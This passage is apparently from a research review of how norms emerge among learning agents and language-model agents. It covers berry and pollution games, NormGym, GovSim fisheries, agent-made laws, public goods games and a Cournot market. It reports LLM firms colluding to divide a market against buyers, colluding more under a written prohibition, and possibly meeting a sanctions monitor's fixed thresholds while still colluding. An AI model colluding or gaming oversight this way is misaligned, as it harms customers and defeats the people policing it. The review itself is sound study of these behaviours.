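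In one of the two games, sixteen agents live in a field with 384 berry sites, each red, green or blue. Half the agents earn 2 for a red berry and 1 for any other, and the other half earn 2 for a green berry and 1 for any other. A site grows a new berry with a probability of 0.0000025 × c per step, where c is the number of sites of its colour, so a field of a single colour grows fastest. Agents can change a site's colour by replanting it. The table gives the most each agent could earn in 1,000 steps if the agents shared the berries equally and none spent time planting.

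| Field | Berries grown | Agent that prefers red | Agent that prefers green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal mixture | 123 | 10 | 10 |
| All red | 369 | 46 | 23 |
| All green | 369 | 23 | 46 |
| All blue | 369 | 23 | 23 |

On these figures, agreeing on any colour leaves every agent better off than the mixture, even those that prefer another colour. But agreement is hard to start, because every agent would rather eat while others plant, and because replanting one green site as red in an evenly mixed field adds almost nothing to growth. Converting the last site in an otherwise red field adds 383 times as much.

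In the other game, agents earn a reward of 1 for each apple they eat, and apples grow faster when one of two types of pollution outweighs the other. The agents therefore face the same two problems as in the first game. They have to agree which type to clean, and some of them have to stop eating apples to do the cleaning.

In both games an agent takes on the colour of its latest work and tends to turn grey when it eats without working, so others can recognise a likely free-rider. Agents can zap each other with a beam. One zap immobilises the target for 25 steps, and a second soon afterwards reduces its reward by 10 and removes it from the game for a while.

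Agents learn the norm as follows.

1. Whenever one agent could zap another, all the agents receive a record of what it saw and whether it fired. Firing counts as disapproval and holding fire as approval.
2. Each agent uses these records to train its own classifier, a neural network that looks at a scene and estimates the probability that the group would disapprove.
3. An agent that zaps another receives an internal bonus if its classifier puts that probability at one half or more, and an internal penalty if it doesn't.
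4. The agent learns how to behave from the sum of these internal rewards and what it earns in the game.

The bonus for punishing in line with the group is 0.2 in the berry game and 1 in the pollution game, where it equals the reward for an apple. The corresponding penalties are 0.4 and 2. The bonus removes the free-rider problem in enforcement by design, since it gives each agent an incentive to punish.

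Vinitsky and colleagues base the bonus on evidence that people are motivated to punish what their group condemns. People also adjust how they punish after watching others punish, according to the 2026 study *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*.

### More reward from the same number of punishments

The comparison groups used the same learning algorithm without the classifier and the internal rewards. Vinitsky and colleagues ran the berry game 20 times and the pollution game ten times. In the berry game, the leading colour filled more than half the field on average when agents had the classifier, and their total reward was higher even after subtracting what they lost through punishment. The pollution game gave a similar result. Agents with the classifier zapped each other about as often as the comparison groups in the berry game and more often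 in the pollution game, so the improvement must have come from a change in whom they zapped.

When half the sites are red and the rest are split evenly among the other colours, the field is still far from a single colour, and berries grow only an eighth faster than in an equal mixture. Runs also differ widely, which the average does not show.

In further tests in the pollution game, agents that trained their classifiers only on sanctions they had observed themselves did better than the comparison groups but worse than agents with the public record. When the classifiers kept learning throughout, total reward rose sharply and then fell, so Vinitsky and colleagues stop training them early, after 50 or 100 million steps depending on the game.

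They are not sure why this is necessary. One possible explanation is that once agents stop free-riding, the classifier no longer receives examples of it and may stop classifying it as behavior the group disapproves of, so free-riding can return. This resembles the drift in Axelrod's metanorms game, where a successful norm also removes the violations that would maintain enforcement.

The method also magnifies whatever pattern appears first, good or bad. If agents happen to plant blue early and punish free-riders, the classifier learns to classify planting blue as approved. Some groups settled on blue fields, although no agent prefers blue berries. According to the table, switching to red would double the reward of half the agents and leave the other half no worse off once the field had changed. As with the pillar in the corridor, no agent can make the switch alone, and here the others may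 also punish it for trying.

A designer could search for better norms before the agents start to learn. *The emergence of division of labour through decentralized social sanctioning* uses simulated evolution to select sanctioning norms under which learning agents divide up work. Repeated searches arrived at similar norms only when the search penalized complicated ones, and those norms brought the group close to its best possible result. The search needs a measure of the group's welfare, which Vinitsky and colleagues' agents do not use.

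Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully explain how their agents settle on one pattern and keep to it. *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (2026) analyses norms as correlated equilibria, in which agents act on a shared signal, as drivers do at a traffic light, and no agent can gain by being the only one to ignore it.

### A norm that an agent can consult but not read

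The learned norm is explicit in a limited sense, because each agent stores its own version of the norm in a classifier separate from the network that chooses its actions. The agent consults this classifier at every step. A researcher can show the same scene to two agents' classifiers and compare the outputs. The copying agents described earlier have no comparable component, because their habits exist only in their running totals.

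But nobody can read the norm as a sentence, and a designer has to retrain the network to change it. The classifier also takes a single image as input, so it can recognise only norms that leave a visible trace. It may learn that the group zaps grey agents without representing what they have done wrong. Such a rule would fail if free-riders could change colour.

Agents can also learn norms written as explicit rules. *Prosocial Norm Emergence in Multiagent Systems* (Mashayekhi, Ajmeri and colleagues, 2020) tests a system of this kind, called Cha, on simulated traffic. When an agent foresees a conflict, it writes a neutral rule, such as "if a car is coming from the right, I may go". It then separately estimates the reward it gets from following the rule and from violating it. As one estimate rises above the other, "may" becomes "must" or "must not". A designer can read the resulting rules directly,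 but has to specify in advance the terms agents use to describe situations and the test for a conflict.

### A taboo on a harmless berry

If enforcement weakens when there is nothing to punish, extra rules might help by giving agents more to punish. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, found such an effect among agents that gather berries, one kind of which is poisonous but causes harm only after a delay. The designers decided which berries were taboo, so the agents only had to learn to enforce and obey the norm, not invent it.

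Without a taboo, an agent has to discover the poison from its own experience. Suppose a berry is worth 1 and the poison reduces the agent's reward by 5 a hundred steps later. With γ at 0.99, a typical value, the agent counts that loss as 5 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 1.8, so the berry is still a bad choice. But the agent has taken a hundred other actions in the meantime, and any of them might have caused the loss. Researchers call this a credit assignment problem. A taboo helps because other agents can punish the eater soon after the meal, which makes the connection between eating and punishment easier to learn.

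Köster and colleagues compared groups with no taboo, groups with a taboo on the poisonous berry, and groups with an additional taboo on a harmless berry. Agents with the poisonous-berry taboo learned to avoid poison better than those with none. The additional taboo, which the researchers call a "silly rule", improved the group's results further.

They attribute this to practice. A taboo deters nobody until enough agents have learned to punish violators, and they can learn this only when there are violators to punish. If untrained agents ate four kinds of berry equally often, a quarter of their meals would be violations if one kind were taboo, and half would be if two kinds were. With two taboos, agents would have twice as many chances to learn whom to punish, and what they learned would apply to both. They would also be punished more often, which would teach them to pay attention to punishment.

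In return, agents give up harmless food, and those that eat it anyway lose more through punishment. These losses continue for as long as the rule lasts, while the advantage appears in the middle stages of learning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the silly rule establishes the useful taboo 300 rounds sooner, that the useful taboo is worth 20 per round, and that agents lose 5 per round by giving up the harmless berry. The group gains 6,000 from the faster start and has lost all of it after 1,200 rounds. A designer might therefore drop the rule once the agents are trained, provided that there are enough other violations to keep them in practice at enforcement. Agents with enforcement already built in would only lose from the silly rule.

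### Warnings and hints

Agents can also show disapproval without punishing. Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh (2024) study this in *Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch*, using a framework called Nest. They simulate an epidemic among 100 agents, 30 of them infected at the start. The agents use Q-learning to decide whether to stay at home or visit a park, a café or a vaccination clinic. The norm forbids infected agents from entering the three public places.

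Healthy agents can respond to a violation by forcing the violator into quarantine, by warning it of this punishment, or by hinting at disapproval, for example by acting coldly. The designers count a warning as half a sanction and a hint as 30 per cent of one. In the punishment-only society, the chance of a sanction is 38 per cent. In the three societies with softer responses, the chance of a sanction is 20 per cent and the chance of a softer response is 18 per cent, so the total chance of a reaction is the same in all four. The table gives averages over 20 runs, taken after the societies had stabilised.

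| Responses to violations | Infected agents staying home | Forced quarantine | Vaccinated | Died | Goal satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | none | 82% | 41% | 0.19 |
| Punishment only | 96% | 0.03 | 37% | 20% | 0.26 |
| Punishment and warnings | 95% | 0.02 | 35% | 21% | 0.26 |
| Punishment and shows of emotion | 95% | 0.02 | 33% | 29% | 0.23 |
| Punishment and hints (Nest) | 99% | 0.00 | 94% | 2% | 0.31 |

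Tzeng and colleagues say that a norm has emerged when 90 per cent of agents follow it. By this measure, self-isolation emerged as a norm in every society where violations drew some response. It emerged soonest where the response was a hint, and next soonest where it was a show of emotion. Agents that received hints also spent the least time in forced quarantine and met their own goals most often.

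The table gives less support to soft responses in general. Shows of emotion produced more deaths than punishment alone. Warnings replaced nearly half of the possible sanctions and left the results almost unchanged, which is useful if sanctions use a lot of resources. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) cites the experiment as showing that both messages and hints enforce norms faster than sanctions alone, but the reported results support this only for hints.

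Isolation alone also cannot explain the low death rate in Nest, because it was only three percentage points higher there than with punishment. Nest was the only society where most agents were vaccinated and nearly all infected agents stayed at home. In the other societies with punishment, far fewer agents were vaccinated than with no responses. One possible reason is that the norm also covers the clinic, and healthy agents look ill to others one time in five, so an agent that goes to be vaccinated risks punishment. That would not explain why hints raised vaccination to 94 per cent. The simulation also assumes that agents understand every hint and never deceive each other.

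Guilt can restrain an agent even when nobody reacts. In Cha, an agent with the right of way compares how much it and the other driver have lost by waiting. Suppose the other driver has lost 12, the agent has lost 2, and the agent tolerates a difference of 4. The actual difference is 10, which exceeds the tolerated one by 6. With a guilt weight of 0.5, the agent subtracts 3 from the value of going first, and after enough such encounters it learns to give way. This calculation requires agents to know each other's losses.

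Among Anagnou and colleagues' evolving agents, signals of disapproval became effective because punishment had first taught the population to eat less in a bad mood. Agents could then restrain each other by affecting moods, without physical sanctions, which suggests how softer signals might come to work. In Nest, by contrast, the designers set the weight of a hint themselves.

### Newcomers to an unfamiliar rule

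Learning from public sanctions is slow. Vinitsky and colleagues' agents took tens of millions of steps to settle on a colour, far more than a robot could take to learn the customs of a new workplace. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a newcomer 200 steps to learn a hidden rule. The newcomer joins an established group of simulated agents in a setting such as a café, and a red cross appears on any agent that breaks the rule. The 50 rules are arbitrary, like Köster and colleagues' silly rule, so that newcomers cannot rely on customs they already know. The newcomer succeeds if it then completes its own task in a new situation without breaking the rule.

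Conventional reinforcement learners trained for a million steps on each rule, but two versions succeeded in only 8.0 and 12.7 per cent of trials. One completed every task when there were no penalties for violations or collisions, but only 10.7 per cent of tasks when there were. Punishment seems to have discouraged it from acting at all instead of teaching it what was allowed. The learners succeeded almost only on rules about where an agent may go, and never on rules about queueing, which depend on the positions of others. Vinitsky and colleagues' agents had an easier task, since an agent's colour showed what it had been doing.

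Three of the seven language models that Li and colleagues tested did better than the reinforcement learners, led by Claude Opus 5 with a success rate of 55.3 per cent. The other four, all smaller models, did worse, succeeding in at most 3.3 per cent of trials. The language models learned mostly from their own punishments, less from those of others, and hardly at all from seeing others comply. In one trial, GPT-5.6 Sol treated it as a rule that agents had to keep a distance from members of other groups. It observed 173 moves by others that broke this rule without punishment, but dropped the rule only when it was punished itself. Li and colleagues also trained a small model on related rules, which raised its success rate from zero to at most 13.7 per cent but didn't make it noticeably better at learning from others.

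Making sanctions public helps only agents that can learn from what happens to others. When Li and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol the rule, its success rate rose from 44.0 to 90.7 per cent. A community that wants newcomers like this model to comply would do better to tell them its rules than to rely on them to learn by watching punishments.

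## Language-model agents sharing a resource or a market

Telling an agent the rule worked well in NormGym, where an agent that knew the rule had little reason to break it. Agents that share a fishery or compete in a market often have a reason to break a norm, and whether a language model obeys then depends partly on how it learns of the norm.

| Route | Example | Is the norm explicit? | Can the agent override it? |
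|---|---|---|---|
| Training | a tendency to contribute to shared projects | no, it exists only in the model's learned parameters | yes, and one sentence in the prompt may be enough |
| Instructions | a ban on collusion in the prompt | yes | yes |
| Talk with other agents | a catch limit agreed in discussion | yes, once somebody states it | yes |
| Consequences from outside | a fine for collusion | yes, if the agents can read the rules | yes for a fine, no for a suspension that stops the agent from acting |

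Experiments usually combine several routes, because even an agent with no rule in its prompt has tendencies from its training.

### Five fishers and a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of one language model share a renewable resource. In the fishing version, a lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents choose their catches privately, the program publishes them, and the agents talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses. Two other versions, about grazing sheep and factories that pollute a river, use the same arithmetic.

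The group can take half the stock each month without shrinking it. With a full lake, that is 10 tons per agent each month, or 120 tons each over a 12-month run. If the agents empty the lake in the first month, they average 20 tons each and get nothing afterwards.

An agent can still gain by taking more than its share. Suppose one agent catches 20 tons in a month while the other four catch 10 each. The lake then recovers only to 80 tons, and the group can refill it by catching 6 tons each the following month. Over the two months, the greedy agent gets 26 tons instead of 20, the others get 16 each instead of 20, and the group loses 10 tons in total.

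Most models of the time could not sustain the resource. GPT-4o did best, sustaining it for the full year in 53.3 per cent of its 15 runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus (46.7 per cent), GPT-4 Turbo (40), Qwen-110B (20) and GPT-4 (6.7). Eight other models in the main comparison never sustained it for the full year, and their resource collapsed within two months on average. Even GPT-4o's agents collected only 66 units each out of a possible 120.

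Part of the problem was poor calculation. When Piatti and colleagues asked single agents how much to harvest, no model chose a sustainable amount more than 30 per cent of the time, and models that did better on this test also made the resource last longer. Talking helped the agents conserve the resource. In most conversations they agreed on limits at or below the sustainable level, and without communication the four most successful models overused the resource by 22 per cent. The agents hardly ever used talk to punish each other, as only about 1 per cent of their remarks fell into a category that covered both punishments and excuses.

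A norm that depends on conversation is vulnerable to agents that did not help form it. Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents manage the resource for three months, then added a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The survival rate fell from 53.3 to 33.3 per cent. In some runs, the original agents persuaded the newcomer to reduce its catch.

Piatti and colleagues also tested universalization, which means asking "what if everybody did that?" before acting. They added a statement to each agent's memory that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a given amount. Across the models tested, the resource lasted four months longer on average and each agent collected 29 more units. However, the amount in the statement was the sustainable catch, which many models could not calculate. The improvement may therefore come from having that number,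 whether or not the agents reasoned morally. *Kant-Q* (2026) builds the same question into the learning rule of much simpler agents, which each catch the full 120 tons in a version of this fishery. Those agents succeed because the algorithm learns a single action for all of them, so none can take more than the others, whereas language-model agents each choose their own catch.

### Agents that write their own laws

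Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested newer models on the fishery and let some groups pass laws. Any agent could write a law, such as a catch limit, as a short computer program. A checker tested the law on a copy of the fishery and showed the voters what it would change. If a majority approved the law, the platform ran it in every later round. By default, the platform took back any catch above the limit. Such a law is an explicit norm with consequences applied from outside, but the agents choose it themselves.

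Rehm also made the game harder. Each agent needs 7 tons a round, and an agent that runs short with no savings left starves and drops out for good. The table gives the share of runs that lasted 12 rounds without any agent starving, with five runs per model in each column.

| Model | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 80% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 100% |
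| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 60% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 60% | 100% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 60% | 20% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 80% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 52.5% | 75% |

The newer models manage the lake better than those of 2024. In Rehm's runs without laws, the lake lasted and at least one agent survived in an average of 72.5 per cent of runs across all eight models, while the best model in GovSim reached 53.3 per cent. The comparison is rough, because Rehm's agents can starve and GovSim's figure includes the sheep and pollution versions, where its models did worse. Rehm also reports that a single agent hardly ever took more than the whole group's sustainable catch, a common failure among the earlier models.

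Agents could also fish too little. In the runs without laws, the Mistral Large 3 agents never overfished and the lake always survived, but on average only 1.6 of the five agents were left at the end.

The benefit of laws is less certain than the averages suggest. A difference this large would arise by chance about 3.5 per cent of the time, but Rehm ran six such tests, and correcting for that raises the figure to 21 per cent.

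### A law that sacrifices a member

In Rehm's harshest version, the lake's capacity falls until it can yield only 28 tons a round, enough for four agents but not five. Without laws, an average of 0.45 agents survived, which gives each agent a 9 per cent chance of surviving. If the group removed one agent early, by lot, and the other four shared the catch, each of the five would have a chance of up to 80 per cent before the draw. A law requiring this would therefore be in every agent's interest before the draw, even though the agent removed would not survive.

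The agents rarely passed such laws. Only one run in 40 lasted to the end without starvation, compared with none when agents couldn't make laws. They did propose removing agents, but 91 of the 118 proposals that named whom to remove would have removed two or more at once, and only one of those 91 passed.

To find out what decides the vote, Rehm took one law from a run and changed what the voters saw. When the ballot named an agent whom the law would remove immediately, 8.3 per cent voted for the law. When the removal would come only in a later round and the ballot showed no victim, 54.7 per cent did. Most voters understood the delayed version, since two-thirds mentioned the removal in their reasons. Hiding the name mattered less than the delay, because only 15 per cent voted for the law when it would immediately remove one unnamed agent.

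A further test shows that instructions can easily override whatever training has instilled. Under the same scarcity, 34 per cent of agents voted for a law that would remove them. Adding a sentence about duty to the community raised this to 91 per cent, while adding one about acting in their own interest instead lowered it to 2.5 per cent. Telling voters that removal required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning, none of which existed, lowered support for removing another agent by 28 percentage points. Telling them that the agent would not survive lowered it by only 10 points.

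In another set of runs, the agents could survive without removing a member because the community started with a treasury of 100 units, enough to cover a shortfall of 7 units a round for all 12 rounds. They still had to pass a law to distribute it, and 11 of 40 runs succeeded, ten of them with all five agents alive. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) also reports self-defeating overuse in groups of agents that share an energy reserve.

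### Choosing a group that can punish

In a fishery, an agent that overfishes reduces its own future catches. A public goods game lacks this incentive for restraint. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran such a game for 15 rounds with seven copies of a model, based on an experiment with people by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach.

1. Every agent chooses between a group that allows sanctions and one that doesn't.
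2. It receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into its group's project. The program multiplies the contributions by 1.6 and divides them equally among the group's members.
3. In the group with sanctions, agents can spend up to 20 further tokens on each other. A token spent on a reward gives the recipient 1 token, and a token spent on punishment takes 3 from the target.

If all seven agents are in the same group, each token an agent contributes returns 1.6 ÷ 7, or 0.23, to that agent. The agent loses 0.77 while the group as a whole gains 0.6. Each agent earns 52 tokens a round if everyone contributes everything and 40 if nobody contributes. An agent that keeps all 20 tokens while the others contribute theirs earns 15.4 more than if it had contributed too. Making this unprofitable would take one punishment token from each of the other six agents, which together would deduct 18 tokens.

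The prompts contained no goal or recommended norm, so any cooperation had to come from the models' training or from the game itself. The first three columns of figures are averages from the experiment, and the last is calculated. Without punishment, an average contribution of c would give the agents an average payoff of 40 + 0.6c. Rewards don't change that average because they only move tokens from one agent to another. The difference between that payoff and the actual one is what the agents lost by punishing each other.

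| Model | Contribution | Chose sanctions | Payoff per round | Lost to punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 100% | 46.8 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 59% | 41.4 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 45.7 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 48.1 | 0.2 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70% | 37.0 | 10.6 |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 100% | 41.5 | 5.2 |
| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 43% | 43.7 | 1.9 |
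| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 43.5 | 2.1 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 39.8 | 3.4 |

The first four are conventional models, and the others are reasoning models, which OpenAI trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Every conventional model contributed more than every reasoning model. Llama 3.3 matched the people in the earlier experiment, who contributed 18.3 tokens on average. The o1-mini agents contributed less and less until cooperation collapsed, and they often argued that contributing nothing would maximise their own payoff. At low and medium settings, o3-mini stayed near a fixed contribution whatever happened.

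Higher contributions did not always bring higher payoffs. GPT-4o agents earned the most because they almost never punished each other, although Llama 3.3 agents contributed five tokens more. The o3-mini agents at the high setting contributed well over half their tokens but ended up with less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. Their sanctions used up more than the whole gain from cooperation. The results for o3-mini at the high setting and for o1-preview each come from a single run, while the others are averages of five.

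All the models used rewards more than punishments, whereas the people had done the opposite. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues wonder whether the models understand deterrence.

Rehm found that reasoning had the opposite effect. In the harshest fishery, turning on extended reasoning raised the share of runs without starvation from 2.5 to 27.5 per cent. One explanation is that an agent that works out its own best move in the public goods game contributes nothing unless it fears punishment, whereas one that works out the consequences in the failing fishery can see that it will probably lose its own place too if it does nothing.

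Rehm's comparison also isolates the effect of reasoning better, because it turns reasoning on and off in the same models, while Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues compare models that differ in other ways. But the effect was not uniform. Groups of Qwen 3.5 Flash lasted 2.8 rounds on average with extended reasoning and 10.4 without it.

The models may also have already known the game. The experiment with people appeared in *Science* in 2006, and public goods games are common in textbooks. Some of the agents that stopped cooperating justified this by citing a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing its move alone. They may have been repeating the standard analysis, as most models did with the ultimatum game. The main patterns remained when Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues changed some of the numbers and rewrote one prompt as a story, so the behaviour does not depend on one exact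 wording. The models could still have recognised the type of game.

### Sellers who divide a market

Restraint in a fishery helps everyone who fishes there, but when sellers restrict output, their customers pay higher prices. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) studies this conflict in a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two firms, each run by a language model, can both make two products. The firms can't communicate, but each sees past outputs, prices and profits and keeps notes on its plans.

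The experiment repeats an earlier one by Lin and colleagues, in which the price of each product is 100 − Q/2, where Q is the total quantity of that product for sale. Each firm can make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50, and the cheaper product is different for each firm. If the firms compete, each makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other. If they divide the market, each makes 60 units of its cheaper product and none of the other, and prices rise from 63 to 70. The table gives the results for one round. The buyers' gain is the most they would have paid minus what they do pay.

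| | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit | Buyers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,444 | 1,444 | 2,689 | 5,578 |
| Divided market | 1,800 | 1,800 | 1,800 | 5,400 |
| Firm 2 also sells 20 units of firm 1's product | 1,200 | 2,000 | 2,500 | 5,700 |

For the firms, dividing the market resembles the rule to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. In this example, a firm can gain 200 in the short run by breaking the norm. The norm gives the firms a collective gain of 711, but the buyers lose 889, most of which goes to the firms, so the collective gain is −178 when the buyers are counted too. Breaking the norm benefits the violator and the buyers by more than it harms the other firm, so an outsider has reason to hope that a firm will break it.

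Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three ways of governing the market:

- No governance: the prompt tells each firm to maximise its long-run profit and says nothing about collusion.
- A stated prohibition: the prompt also forbids coordinating output, dividing the market and restricting production to raise prices. It warns that decisions may be monitored, but nothing happens to violators.
- Published rules with sanctions: a program watches for specialised production, dominance of a product by one firm, and suspiciously similar behaviour. A firm that triggers it first gets a warning, then fines of 35, 75 or 100 per cent of its profit for the round, and finally a suspension. Each firm sees its own status and the other firm's in every round and can recover its standing by changing its behaviour.

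The experiments used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each paired with itself and with the others, for 90 runs under each form of governance. A collusion score from 0 to 4 measures how much more the firms specialised, and how much more one firm dominated each product, than under competition.

| | No governance | Stated prohibition | Rules with sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
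| Runs with severe collusion (score of 4) | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Firms' total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The prohibition made little difference on average, and GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it (a score of 3.60) than without it (2.93). Rules with sanctions reduced collusion in all six pairings.

The size of the fines helps to explain why. In the worked example, a firm gains 356 a round when the market is divided. The lowest fine is 35 per cent of 1,800, or 630, which cancels that gain if the program catches at least 56 per cent of violations. Deterrence was far from complete, however. The program issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and acted in 81 of the 90 runs.

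The comparison favours the sanctions because firms under the enforced rules also received regular reports on their conduct and advice to diversify their production, while firms under the written prohibition received neither. No group received the reports without the fines, so the experiment can't separate the effect of information from that of punishment.

The collusion score also overlaps with what the program was policing, so a firm could improve its score without helping buyers. In the worked example, if both firms made 30 units of each product, prices would stay at 70 and each firm would earn 1,500, more than under competition. The score would be 0 because neither firm specialises or dominates. The program might detect how similar the firms' outputs were, but the score would not reflect it. The lower profits don't prove that buyers gained either, because fines are subtracted from them.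 Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms might learn to satisfy fixed thresholds while continuing to collude.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) supports the main comparison with a different model, DeepSeek-V3.1, and firms that set prices instead of quantities. A warning in the prompt lowered prices but left them above the competitive level. Subtracting expected damages from the firms' payoffs brought prices close to that level, and adding an active new competitor worked best. Wording mattered here too, as one of two standard prompts produced significantly higher prices than the other, though neither told the firms to collude. Subtracting damages removed this difference.

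One sentence about duty persuaded agents to vote for their own removal, but a list of prohibitions barely affected the sellers. A likely reason is that the removal vote was a single decision, while the sellers had instructions to maximise profit and saw the profit from each choice round after round. In GovSim, the added statement about overfishing agreed with the agents' long-term interests, whereas the prohibition on collusion conflicted with the sellers' interests and with another instruction in the same prompt.

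### Harm to people outside the group

Sellers can charge high prices without having a norm. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) points out that collusion depends on how sellers would react if one of them cut its price. In a cartel, the others would respond with cuts that made the first cut unprofitable. If they would not respond this way, prices may be high only because the agents misread the market. By Axelrod's definition, the first case is a norm, because the sellers punish violations, and the second is not. Buyers pay the same price in both cases, but the remedies differ. Fines can outweigh the profit from a cartel, but they may do little to change the prices of sellers that don't realise they could earn more by charging less.

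The distinction also matters for designers who want agents to cooperate. If a seller asks "what if everybody did that?" about raising its output, the answer is that prices would fall and every seller would earn less. A seller that considers only sellers' interests will conclude that they should all restrict output, as a cartel does. An agent trained to protect its group's shared interests might therefore look after a lake well but also overcharge customers. To prevent the overcharging, the designer has to specify that buyers' losses count too.

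The Cournot experiment represents buyers only as a formula that turns output into a price, so they can't complain, punish a firm or find another supplier. The market is also unusually easy to divide because it has only two sellers and no new entrants. Real buyers would have more ways to defend themselves, and Garra's result with an additional competitor suggests that these defenses could matter as much as fines.
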